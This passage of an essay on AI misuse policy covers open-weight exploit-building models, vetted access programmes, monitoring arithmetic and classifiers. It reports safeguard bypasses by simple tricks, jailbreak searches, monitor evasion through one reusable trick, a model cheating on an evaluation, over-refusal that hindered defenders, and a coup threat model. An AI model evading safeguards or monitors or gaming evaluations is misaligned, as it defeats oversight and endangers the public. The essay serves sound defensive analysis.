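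The argument about logging is less certain. Both of the 2025 attackers used a hosted model despite the risk, so logging doesn't deter everyone. But logging did help Anthropic discover them, and it couldn't have if they had used a private copy of GLM-5.2.

Running GLM-5.2 privately also required eight Nvidia H200 chips, by Saxe's estimate. Buying them would cost far more than the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 professional's whole operation, but attackers could rent the chips or pay another criminal for access. GLM-5.2 was therefore likely to help organised syndicates first, then spread to weaker actors as the criminal market developed and smaller versions appeared.

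### GLM-5.3 combined both concerns

The dispute between Anthropic and Saxe depended on the best closed model being better at building exploits than the best model attackers could run privately. Within months, Z.ai's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had made up much of the difference.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in September 2026. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at that level to become widely available in six to 12 months, but it took about four.

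GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same tricks didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but added that defenders could benefit from the model too.

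Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but other evidence also supports it. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Of the models Z.ai compared in its own tests, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were better at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

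However, high scores can overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but cheated to get correct answers in a separate evaluation. A test against real, current software is more informative.

### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran such a test in autumn 2026. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixes a security flaw, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix to work out what the flaw was. Turning that information into an attack used to take so much time and expertise that few people could do it before the update arrived.

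*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers gave it only information that was public when each version came out. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything, which an attacker could have used to steal saved passwords. The researchers worked offline and gave the model up to 48 hours per version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

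Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which is RAND's limit for an entire OC1 operation. But that excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. That is more than an OC2 professional could afford, but well within an OC3 syndicate's budget.

Given these two costs, an attack could spread from strong actors to weaker ones. A syndicate could pay for the preparation once, then attack each new version cheaply or sell the finished system to others, including amateurs who might need to know very little to use it. If the syndicate spent $100,000 at the start and $1,000 on each of 50 weekly releases, its average cost would be $3,000 per release.

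The model may be less reliable than six successes out of six suggests, because the successes weren't independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all used the same additional flaw, which Mozilla hadn't known about. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

The result is still plausible given what other models can do. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. An attacker needs only one usable flaw in each release. If a release contained five fixes and a model had an independent 8-in-18 chance of exploiting each, its chance of building at least one working exploit would be about 95%.

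Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, using the same model and a similar budget to the Firefox attacks, but none succeeded. They warned that better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might change that. For the time being, many more actors could attack Firefox users, but attacking Chrome users this way still seemed to require a stronger actor.

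The experiment is also relevant to Saxe's argument about monitoring. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai, and described the work as a security exercise, and no safeguard stopped them. An attacker might not have needed private hardware to avoid being stopped, although the hosting companies could still have kept records.

### Flaws found and damage done

All this evidence is about what AI can do to software, which is different from the harm people suffer. Fasano and colleagues report that by September 2026, defenders using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Many were serious. When human experts checked 198 of the model's earlier reports, they agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But a flaw causes no damage until someone exploits it, and a defender who finds it first can have it fixed.

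Finding flaws is less helpful when people can't fix them as quickly. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Each fix also creates a patch gap, the time between its release and its installation, when attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals. Suppose a company publishes 100 fixes a year and users take four weeks to receive each one. Attackers then have 100 flaws to exploit for four weeks each, or 400 flaw-weeks. If AI increases the number of fixes to 1,000 and the company cuts the delay to one week, attackers get 1,000 flaw-weeks. The software is safer once everyone has updated it, but until then attackers have more published flaws to exploit.

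A surge in disclosures can therefore mean that defenders are winning, that attackers have more opportunities, or both. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as earlier tools for finding flaws did, but think the transition could be difficult. Saxe noted in June that defenders had been fixing newly discovered flaws much faster than attackers had been exploiting them.

In October there was still little evidence that GLM-5.3 had caused damage. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. If building exploits had been the only obstacle for criminals, some visible attacks might have followed quickly. But criminals still had to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and make money from it.

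But a quiet month is weak evidence of safety. Investigators can take a long time to work out how an attack happened, and victims often keep attacks secret. Attackers who run a model privately also leave no record with its developer, so an attack that used GLM-5.3 might look like any other.

The damage is likely to depend heavily on how quickly people install updates. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. But a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight models to do the most harm to industrial systems, security cameras and building controls, which their owners rarely update and often don't monitor. A browser exploit may be useful for only a few days, but one for a neglected camera system could work for years, long enough for even slow and unskilled attackers to get it.

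## Who should be given access to the most capable models?

Who should get access to a capability depends on the kind of harm it can do. A developer can reduce fraud by making accounts harder to replace, but that does little to stop someone who needs to make a weapon only once. Checks on customers are also unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence agency. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both built programmes that give vetted users more access than the public gets, so there is now some evidence about how such programmes work.

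### A different rule for each kind of harm

A developer can reduce a volume harm by making each criminal less productive, even if it doesn't keep all of them out. On a hosted model, it can limit or block accounts and check who holds them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that high costs can also deter malicious users.

Suppose a scammer's account earns $50 a day and the developer bans it after 20 days, when it has earned $1,000. If a new account requires only another email address, the ban costs the scammer almost nothing. If it requires a stolen identity and a working bank card that together cost $600, the scammer keeps only $400. If the developer also halves what each account can do in a day, the account earns only $500 and the scammer loses $100.

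Even honest users dislike identity checks, so developers don't apply them to everyone. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, Anthropic may ask for identification in specific situations, such as routine reviews of its platform.

For a single-event harm, a ban may come too late, so it makes more sense to withhold one narrow capability from everyone except vetted users. In the earlier example, ten million people were able to cause a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year was 63%. If all of them needed a model's help and only 10,000 vetted scientists could get it, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Even if those scientists were ten times as likely to attack as everyone else, the chance would be about 1%.

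Vetting can fail because the people who would gain most from AI may have good credentials. The scientists whom Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 were trained, so they might have passed a check of qualifications alone. A developer also needs to know what the work is for and who supervises it.

Customer checks matter least for ceiling harms by states. A state can apply through a front company, train its own model or steal the weights of someone else's. Once it has the weights, it can remove the safeguards and use the model without the developer's approval. Protecting the weights from theft is therefore more useful than asking customers for more documents. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillers using thousands of fake accounts, so identity checks help a little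 by making distillation more expensive.

The other defence against a state is to give the makers of browsers and operating systems a model months before an attacker has anything similar, so that they can fix the flaws the attacker would have used.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

All these rules inconvenience honest people. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, offer a way to decide when that is justified. They divide misuse into three stages: a malicious actor gets a capability, uses it to cause harm, and faces the consequences while victims seek a remedy. With sexualised deepfakes, for example, a developer can stop its model from making the images, a social network can stop people from sharing them, and courts can punish whoever made them.

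The earlier the intervention, the more legitimate use it tends to block, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They therefore prefer the later stages where those work. In their view, the case for restricting a capability is strongest when some or all of these conditions hold:

- the possible harm is especially large;
- measures at the later stages don't work well enough alone;
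- the developer can aim the restriction at misuse without blocking much else.

Pandemic weapons meet the first two conditions easily, because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Fraud mostly doesn't meet them, since banks can stop payments and the police can sometimes recover money.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a restriction on biology questions wastes an hour a year for each of 100,000 researchers, at a cost of $100 an hour, or $10 million in total. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000, it prevents $100 million of expected damage. Suppose a restriction on persuasive writing also wastes an hour a year for each of 100 million users, at $20 an hour, and prevents $500 million of fraud. It costs $2 billion, four times what it saves. The biology result depends on a probability that nobody can measure,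 but the benefit would still equal the cost if the restriction lowered the chance of a pandemic by only one in a million.

Decisions about access should depend on more than the kind of harm. Sexualised deepfakes are a volume harm, yet blocking them at the first stage hinders few legitimate users, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a fake nude of a real person. Exploit-building is much harder to restrict without hindering legitimate users, because defenders often build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and the same exploit would work just as well for an attacker.

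### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave Mythos Preview, the exploit-building model described earlier, to organisations that maintain important software, and withheld it from the public. The first partners included Apple and Microsoft, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* The project had about 50 partners by May. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, including power and healthcare companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

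Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, shows that the partners passed the 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier within about six weeks. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Although the programme was aimed at major cyberattacks, one bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

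Fixing the flaws went more slowly. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

The gap between findings and fixes was still there in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an outside count by the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

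Those totals make the project look worse than it was, for two reasons. First, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that by early October, people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has confirmed and sent to them. Second, Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and those fixes could be most of the total. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of flaws verified through the project at 129,000 or more.

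Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic withheld the details because attackers could use them before users install the fixes, which is sensible but makes the results hard to check.

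None of these counts measures how many attacks the project prevented. The head start was also short, at five months, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by September. That was valuable for companies that can fix their own code in weeks, but much less so for volunteer projects with a long queue of unconfirmed reports.

### One model under two names

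Glasswing raised a problem for Anthropic, which had a model that millions of customers could use for ordinary work but that it considered too dangerous to sell to them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders.

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered this switch to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 didn't have the cybersecurity restrictions.

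In early tests of the safeguards, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects that some jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them widely. That goal suits volume harms better than single-event harms.

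This caution hindered honest users, especially biologists, because the weaker model answered most biology questions. Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. By the time it launched Fable 5.1, the biology safeguards stepped in 85% less often on basic biology and medical questions, and interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards had fallen by about 60% per session. Part of the drop in cybersecurity interruptions came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, though Anthropic still didn't allow it to help turn them into exploits.

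The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. Paying customers can use Fable, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes to Mythos, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work. Anthropic merged Glasswing into these tiers in October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
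|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff test security by attacking it | Building exploits and breaking into systems with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The most dangerous techniques | Up to 25 | None |

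Applicants must prove more at each higher tier. An individual needs a government ID, while an in-house attack team must show that it has an established security programme, that its members are skilled and that someone with authority approves each test. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

The programme also requires applicants to protect their accounts, because a criminal who steals an approved account avoids the vetting. Red Team applicants, for example, must use devices that their organisation controls and run background checks on staff. By default, customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

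Some defenders can benefit without using Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested fix. The customer can't ask for an exploit. I think this is the most promising of the arrangements because it gives a small company much of the defensive benefit without anyone having to decide how far to trust that company, though it won't help people whose work requires building exploits.

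### OpenAI's cyber and biology programmes

OpenAI made its cyber models more widely available from the start. In April 2026, when about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Users who passed stronger checks got more powerful capabilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differed across three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to build an exploit for a published flaw. For a vetted user, it built the exploit and a harmless target to test it on, but it wouldn't attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group of defenders, would also attack a live system.

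In August, OpenAI reorganised its tiers under the name Daybreak. Approved individuals and organisations can both apply. Daybreak Blue gives them the general-purpose model without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system:

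| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue therefore adds little because the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests, and almost all of the increase comes with Red. These figures measure willingness, though, and the cyber model wasn't always more skilled. It did worse than the general-purpose model on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were less detailed. So access rules often control what a model agrees to do more than what it is able to do, and someone who steals an approved account gets the full increase in willingness.

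OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November and put it in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, a level that GPT-5.6-Cyber hadn't reached. At first, OpenAI offered it only to users with Daybreak Red approval. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the model found 81 severe flaws in Firefox and developed 948 exploits for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers.

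For biology, OpenAI grants trusted access to organisations rather than individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove who they are and to describe research that fits their institution's purpose. Approved uses include developing vaccines, studying genomes and working on public health. The organisation must name someone to watch for insider threats and must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable model for biology.

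These conditions address the biological risk better than an identity check alone would. A lone researcher can't supply the supervision that OpenAI asks for, and supervision is the best protection against a scientist with real credentials and bad intentions. However, the effects are hard to judge because nobody can count the people who would have made a pathogen if a model had helped them, whereas cyber defenders can at least count the flaws they have fixed.

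### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can overrule a developer's decision about access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department acted after concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it had to cut off everyone. It restored access on 1 July.

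Export controls restrict access by nationality, which makes some sense if the worry is a rival state and the harm grows with the most capable actor. They do nothing to stop an American fraudster or an American who wants to start a pandemic. In this case they also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for.

The episode supported identity checks in a way Anthropic hadn't planned. If a developer knows who its customers are, a government can order it to remove some of them. If it doesn't, an order may shut down the whole service.

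The government has stayed involved since. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organisations, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to US organisations at first. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists with the government. Lawfare's analysis treats this as a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order on AI models disclaims any licensing requirement.

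### Does vetting favour large organisations?

Large companies have the certificates, lawyers and security staff that applications require. They were also first in the queue for Glasswing. A security firm that gets a better model months before its competitors gains a commercial advantage, which is why Axios called the two developers "kingmakers" in June. Those left out may be the ones who need help most, such as a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies rely on, or a small water company with one technician.

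Developers have responded with easier routes to access and with subsidies. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. A small testing firm can reach the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can provide some evidence of recent work. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

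This answers only part of the objection. Credits make a model cheaper, but they don't give a water company staff who know how to use it or time to install the fixes. A product that finds and repairs flaws automatically would probably help such a company more than approval to use a powerful model.

### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Defenders tend to follow the rules, while attackers can lie, steal an account or switch to a model with no safeguards. A restriction could therefore hinder defenders a great deal and attackers very little. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

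In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's account of blocked work, Helton compares vetting to the checks that banks make on new customers. American law made banks responsible for what criminal customers did with their money, so banks began checking who their customers were. The comparison suggests why developers might be too cautious. A company that fears blame for an attack may refuse a hundred honest requests to avoid granting one bad one.

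Restricting access to a model can hurt defenders more than attackers if attackers have a good alternative. Suppose the restriction would halve what each side can do with AI if neither had another model. If attackers can download one that is 90% as good, they lose only a tenth, while defenders lose half until they switch. Defenders could download the same model, but many companies have rules about which software they may use, and some will wait for permission that an attacker doesn't need.

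Vetting is the main answer, since it lets a developer lift the restriction for defenders and keep it for everyone else. It works only if approval is quick. A two-day wait is tolerable for most work, but a team that discovers an intruder on Friday night can't wait two weeks for a higher tier of access. The developer should approve hospitals, utilities and emergency response firms before they need the model.

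### When the strongest actor is the developer

Restricting a model also concentrates power in whoever controls it. So far, "the most capable actor" has meant a hostile state or an expert team, but it could also be an AI company or the government that supervises it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate. The paper describes exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities by a few people as one of the dangers.

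Developers already have better models than their customers do. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) described attacks built with an unreleased research model. One took control of a Linux system without the user clicking anything, and others worked against Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows. Anthropic did this to help defenders. But vetting customers doesn't restrain a developer's own staff, and withholding a model leaves them as the only people who can use it.

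Wider access can lower the risk that one actor seizes control, because that risk depends on how far the strongest actor is ahead of everyone who might resist it. Suppose a company's internal model gives its leaders a strength of 10, while the courts, the legislature, rival companies and the press rely on models with a strength of 4. Giving those institutions a model with a strength of 9 would cut the company's lead from 6 to 1 without making the company any stronger. The institutions could then check the company's claims, protect their own computers and notice an attempt to seize control.

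*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access to a model increases. This is right for fraud and pandemic weapons, where each extra user may be another attacker. A coup by the model's owner is an exception, because the extra users are the ones who could stop it.

The argument is stronger for sharing a model with several independent institutions than for giving it to everybody. Sharing it with 20 well-chosen organisations could remove most of a developer's lead. Expanding access from 20 to 20 million would add little protection against a coup and could add a lot of single-event risk. Access alone may not be enough, because a company that can run a million copies of a model still has a large advantage over a court that can afford ten.

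OpenAI makes a related case for Daybreak, arguing that advanced defensive capabilities shouldn't belong to only a few. But it has a commercial reason to want more customers, and under its programme it still decides who they are. If concentrated power is the concern, someone outside both the developer and the government needs a say in that decision.

### Rules for three capabilities

Suppose a developer hosts a model with three worrying abilities. It can hold thousands of friendly conversations at once, help people overcome problems in making a dangerous virus, and turn software flaws into exploits. The rules below follow from the kinds of harm involved, but the specific limits are only examples.

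| Capability | What everyone gets | Who gets more | Further protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with strangers | Up to 100 conversations a day | Companies with a verified identity and payment record | Bans, and a cost to opening new accounts |
| Help with making dangerous viruses | General biology, but not this | Supervised teams at institutions that do this research | Reports of misuse within a day |
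| Building exploits | Finding and fixing flaws | Authorised testers, for systems they have permission to attack | Early access for software makers, strong protection for the weights |

A hotel chain that wants to answer 20,000 guests a day would pass the first check easily. A scam syndicate that wants to run 50,000 conversations a day would need 500 ordinary accounts, which would cost $300,000 at $600 each, and it would have to pay again to replace any the developer banned. A few small-time scammers would stay within the limit and go unnoticed, which is acceptable because each can do only limited damage.

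The virus rule has to be stricter about individuals. A vaccine laboratory with a biosafety committee would get access for named staff. A biology graduate working alone wouldn't, even with a plausible and honest reason. That is unfair to the graduate, but the developer can't tell an honest applicant from the rare one who would use the help to start a pandemic. The graduate can still join a laboratory that has access, where other people would see the work.

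A two-person security testing firm should be able to qualify for help with exploits by showing certificates and a client's written permission. A water company would get a scanning product that returns fixes. A foreign intelligence agency might get through with a convincing front company, so the developer shouldn't rely on the application form to stop it. The developer should spend more on protecting the weights and getting flaws fixed early. It should also give the full model to a few independent bodies that can examine what the developer's own staff are able to do.

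The developer should review the exploit rule every few months, because once criminals can download a model that builds exploits equally well, the rule mainly slows down honest testers. The developer can change the limits on conversations whenever fraud changes, since it will see the results and can correct a mistake. It should be slowest to relax the virus rule, because an outbreak might be the first sign that it had relaxed the rule too far.

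## How much of a model's use has to be monitored?

How closely a developer has to monitor its users depends mainly on how many harmful requests a person misusing the model has to make. The developer has thousands of chances to notice a scammer who needs thousands of replies, but only a few to notice someone who needs a few answers to finish making a weapon, and that person may have used the answers before anyone reads the conversation. Vetting reduces the number of people to worry about, but it can't show what they do once they have access.

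### The chance of catching a user

If a developer flags each harmful request independently with probability r, the chance of catching the user at least once in k harmful requests is 1 − (1 − r)^k. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at a catastrophe.

| Harmful requests the user needs | Chance of catching the user if r is 5% | Value of r that gives a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
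| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

A developer that reviewed one conversation in 20 at random would catch 5% of the harmful ones on average, if the reviewers recognised every harmful one they saw. A scammer who holds 50 conversations a day would then have an 8% chance of getting through the first day unnoticed. Sampling can contain long-running mass abuse like this because the frauds that succeed before the scammer is banned do limited damage.

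The same sampling has a 77% chance of missing someone who needs only five answers. It may also catch people too late, since with r at 5%, the first flag comes on average at the twentieth request, after the model has answered the first 19. Banning a scammer at that point still prevents most of the fraud, but the developer can't take back an answer that a weapon-maker already has. If a few answers could lead to a catastrophe, the developer has to check nearly every request and block the dangerous ones before the user gets an answer.

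### When one trick hides every request

The formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of being flagged. In practice, someone who finds a way to hide one harmful request will use it for the rest. Suppose one attacker in five knows a trick that always works, and the developer flags 6.25% of the other attackers' requests. The average flag rate is still 5%, but the chance of catching an attacker who makes 100 requests is now about 80% instead of 99.4%. It stays at 80% even after a thousand requests, because attackers who know the trick are never flagged.

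*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much effort it takes to get past safeguards instead of assuming a fixed catch rate. In its hypothetical example, a developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. The developer adds the time a banned user would need to open a new account, then compares the total with the time novices would be willing to spend to estimate how many would give up.

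A trick that works on every request also changes this calculation. If each harmful answer takes ten hours of effort, 50 answers take 500 hours, which would put off most amateurs. If someone can find a trick that works every time by searching for 100 hours, the effort is 100 hours whether they want 50 answers or 5,000. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, pay people who report new tricks, and update its defences every day.

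Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two similar classifiers tended to agree. A classifier and a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity, made more independent errors and together caught more attacks.

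Some misuse also consists of requests that each look innocuous. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines this problem. For such requests, r may be close to zero, so making more of them barely raises the chance that one is flagged. To detect the misuse, the developer has to assess the requests together.

### Greenblatt's case for two kinds of safeguard

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt used the detection formula to argue that bioterrorism and cybercrime need different safeguards. At the time, users could fairly easily get models to answer requests they were supposed to refuse. Greenblatt thought developers could still prevent catastrophic misuse by making it hard for anyone to continue sending such requests.

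For bioterrorism, Greenblatt imagined a small team of people who aren't top experts and keep getting stuck. AI would give them many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give, probably over hundreds or thousands of requests. He proposed removing the relevant biology from the main model's training data. People who needed it could use a separate service with identity checks and a higher price, perhaps five times as high. Several different AI monitors would score every request there, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone caught would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI.

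The 99.4% figure comes from Greenblatt's example, in which a terrorist needs 100 answers and the monitors catch each request 5% of the time while sending 0.1% of harmless requests to reviewers. He acknowledged that many attackers would weaken this protection. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. He therefore suggested a rule that the developer would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into users trying to build bioweapons.

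Cybercrime is different because thousands of people already work as paid hackers. Greenblatt argued that unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. He guessed that a developer might be able to keep damage below $100 million just by keeping criminal requests below about 100,000. The developer could accept missing many of these requests, estimate the total damage and tighten its checks if the total grew too large. It would have to run these checks on its main service, because it can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that is good at programming.

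Critics replied that the monitors are AI models too, and that attackers had often beaten detection systems in at least half of their attempts. Greenblatt answered that attackers in such experiments could usually practise until something worked, whereas a ban would cut a real attacker's practice short. Both sides agreed that more robust monitors would make the plan cheaper, but neither had a real test of the whole plan to show whether it needed them.

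Greenblatt's monitoring plan for bioterrorism depends most on how many answers an attacker needs. He mentions that between one and 30 very good answers might be enough, but doubts that these would help much. If monitoring caught 5% of such answers, the chance of stopping the user would range from 5% for one answer to 79% for 30. Most trained people have fewer gaps in their knowledge than novices, so they may need fewer answers. His monitoring would work least well on them, and they may also add the most to the risk.

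Cybercrime has changed since he wrote. One exploit for a popular browser could be worth more to an attacker than thousands of routine requests, so the ability to build exploits now needs safeguards closer to his for biology. AI agents also make it harder to say what counts as a request. A single instruction can start hours of work, so the developer sees fewer messages from the user. But the developer can also see the agent's actions, and monitoring each one gives more chances to notice an attack.

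### A hundred thousand false alarms a day

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, reviewers would receive five harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Reviewing the flagged requests at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every 200 working days, and might well miss it after so many false alarms. A much better monitor that caught 95% of the harmful requests would still produce more than 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

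Moving sensitive biology to a separate, vetted service makes review much easier. The numbers below are invented. We assume that vetting keeps out most attackers and that the smaller volume lets the developer set its monitor to flag more readily.

| | Everything on one service | Vetted biology service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
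| Harmful requests caught | 5% | 50% |
| False alarms to review | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Real cases found | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers find the same number of real cases with a hundredth of the work. They also find half of the harmful requests on the vetted service, so a user who needs ten answers there has about a one-in-1,000 chance of getting all ten without being flagged.

Some of the people behind the other 90 harmful requests will try the main service after they fail the vetting, so the developer has to make sure that it can't help them. The developer can refuse their requests or send them to a weaker model, and can do either far more readily than it can call in a reviewer. Greenblatt suggested that a developer might have people read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests but divert the most suspicious 2%. An honest user whom the developer diverts by mistake gets a worse answer,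 but no employee has to read the conversation.

### Classifiers that act before the answer

Anthropic already checks requests in real time. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe looks in every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks each exchange first, and it adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate classifier examines the exchange too. The system keeps checking while the model writes, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

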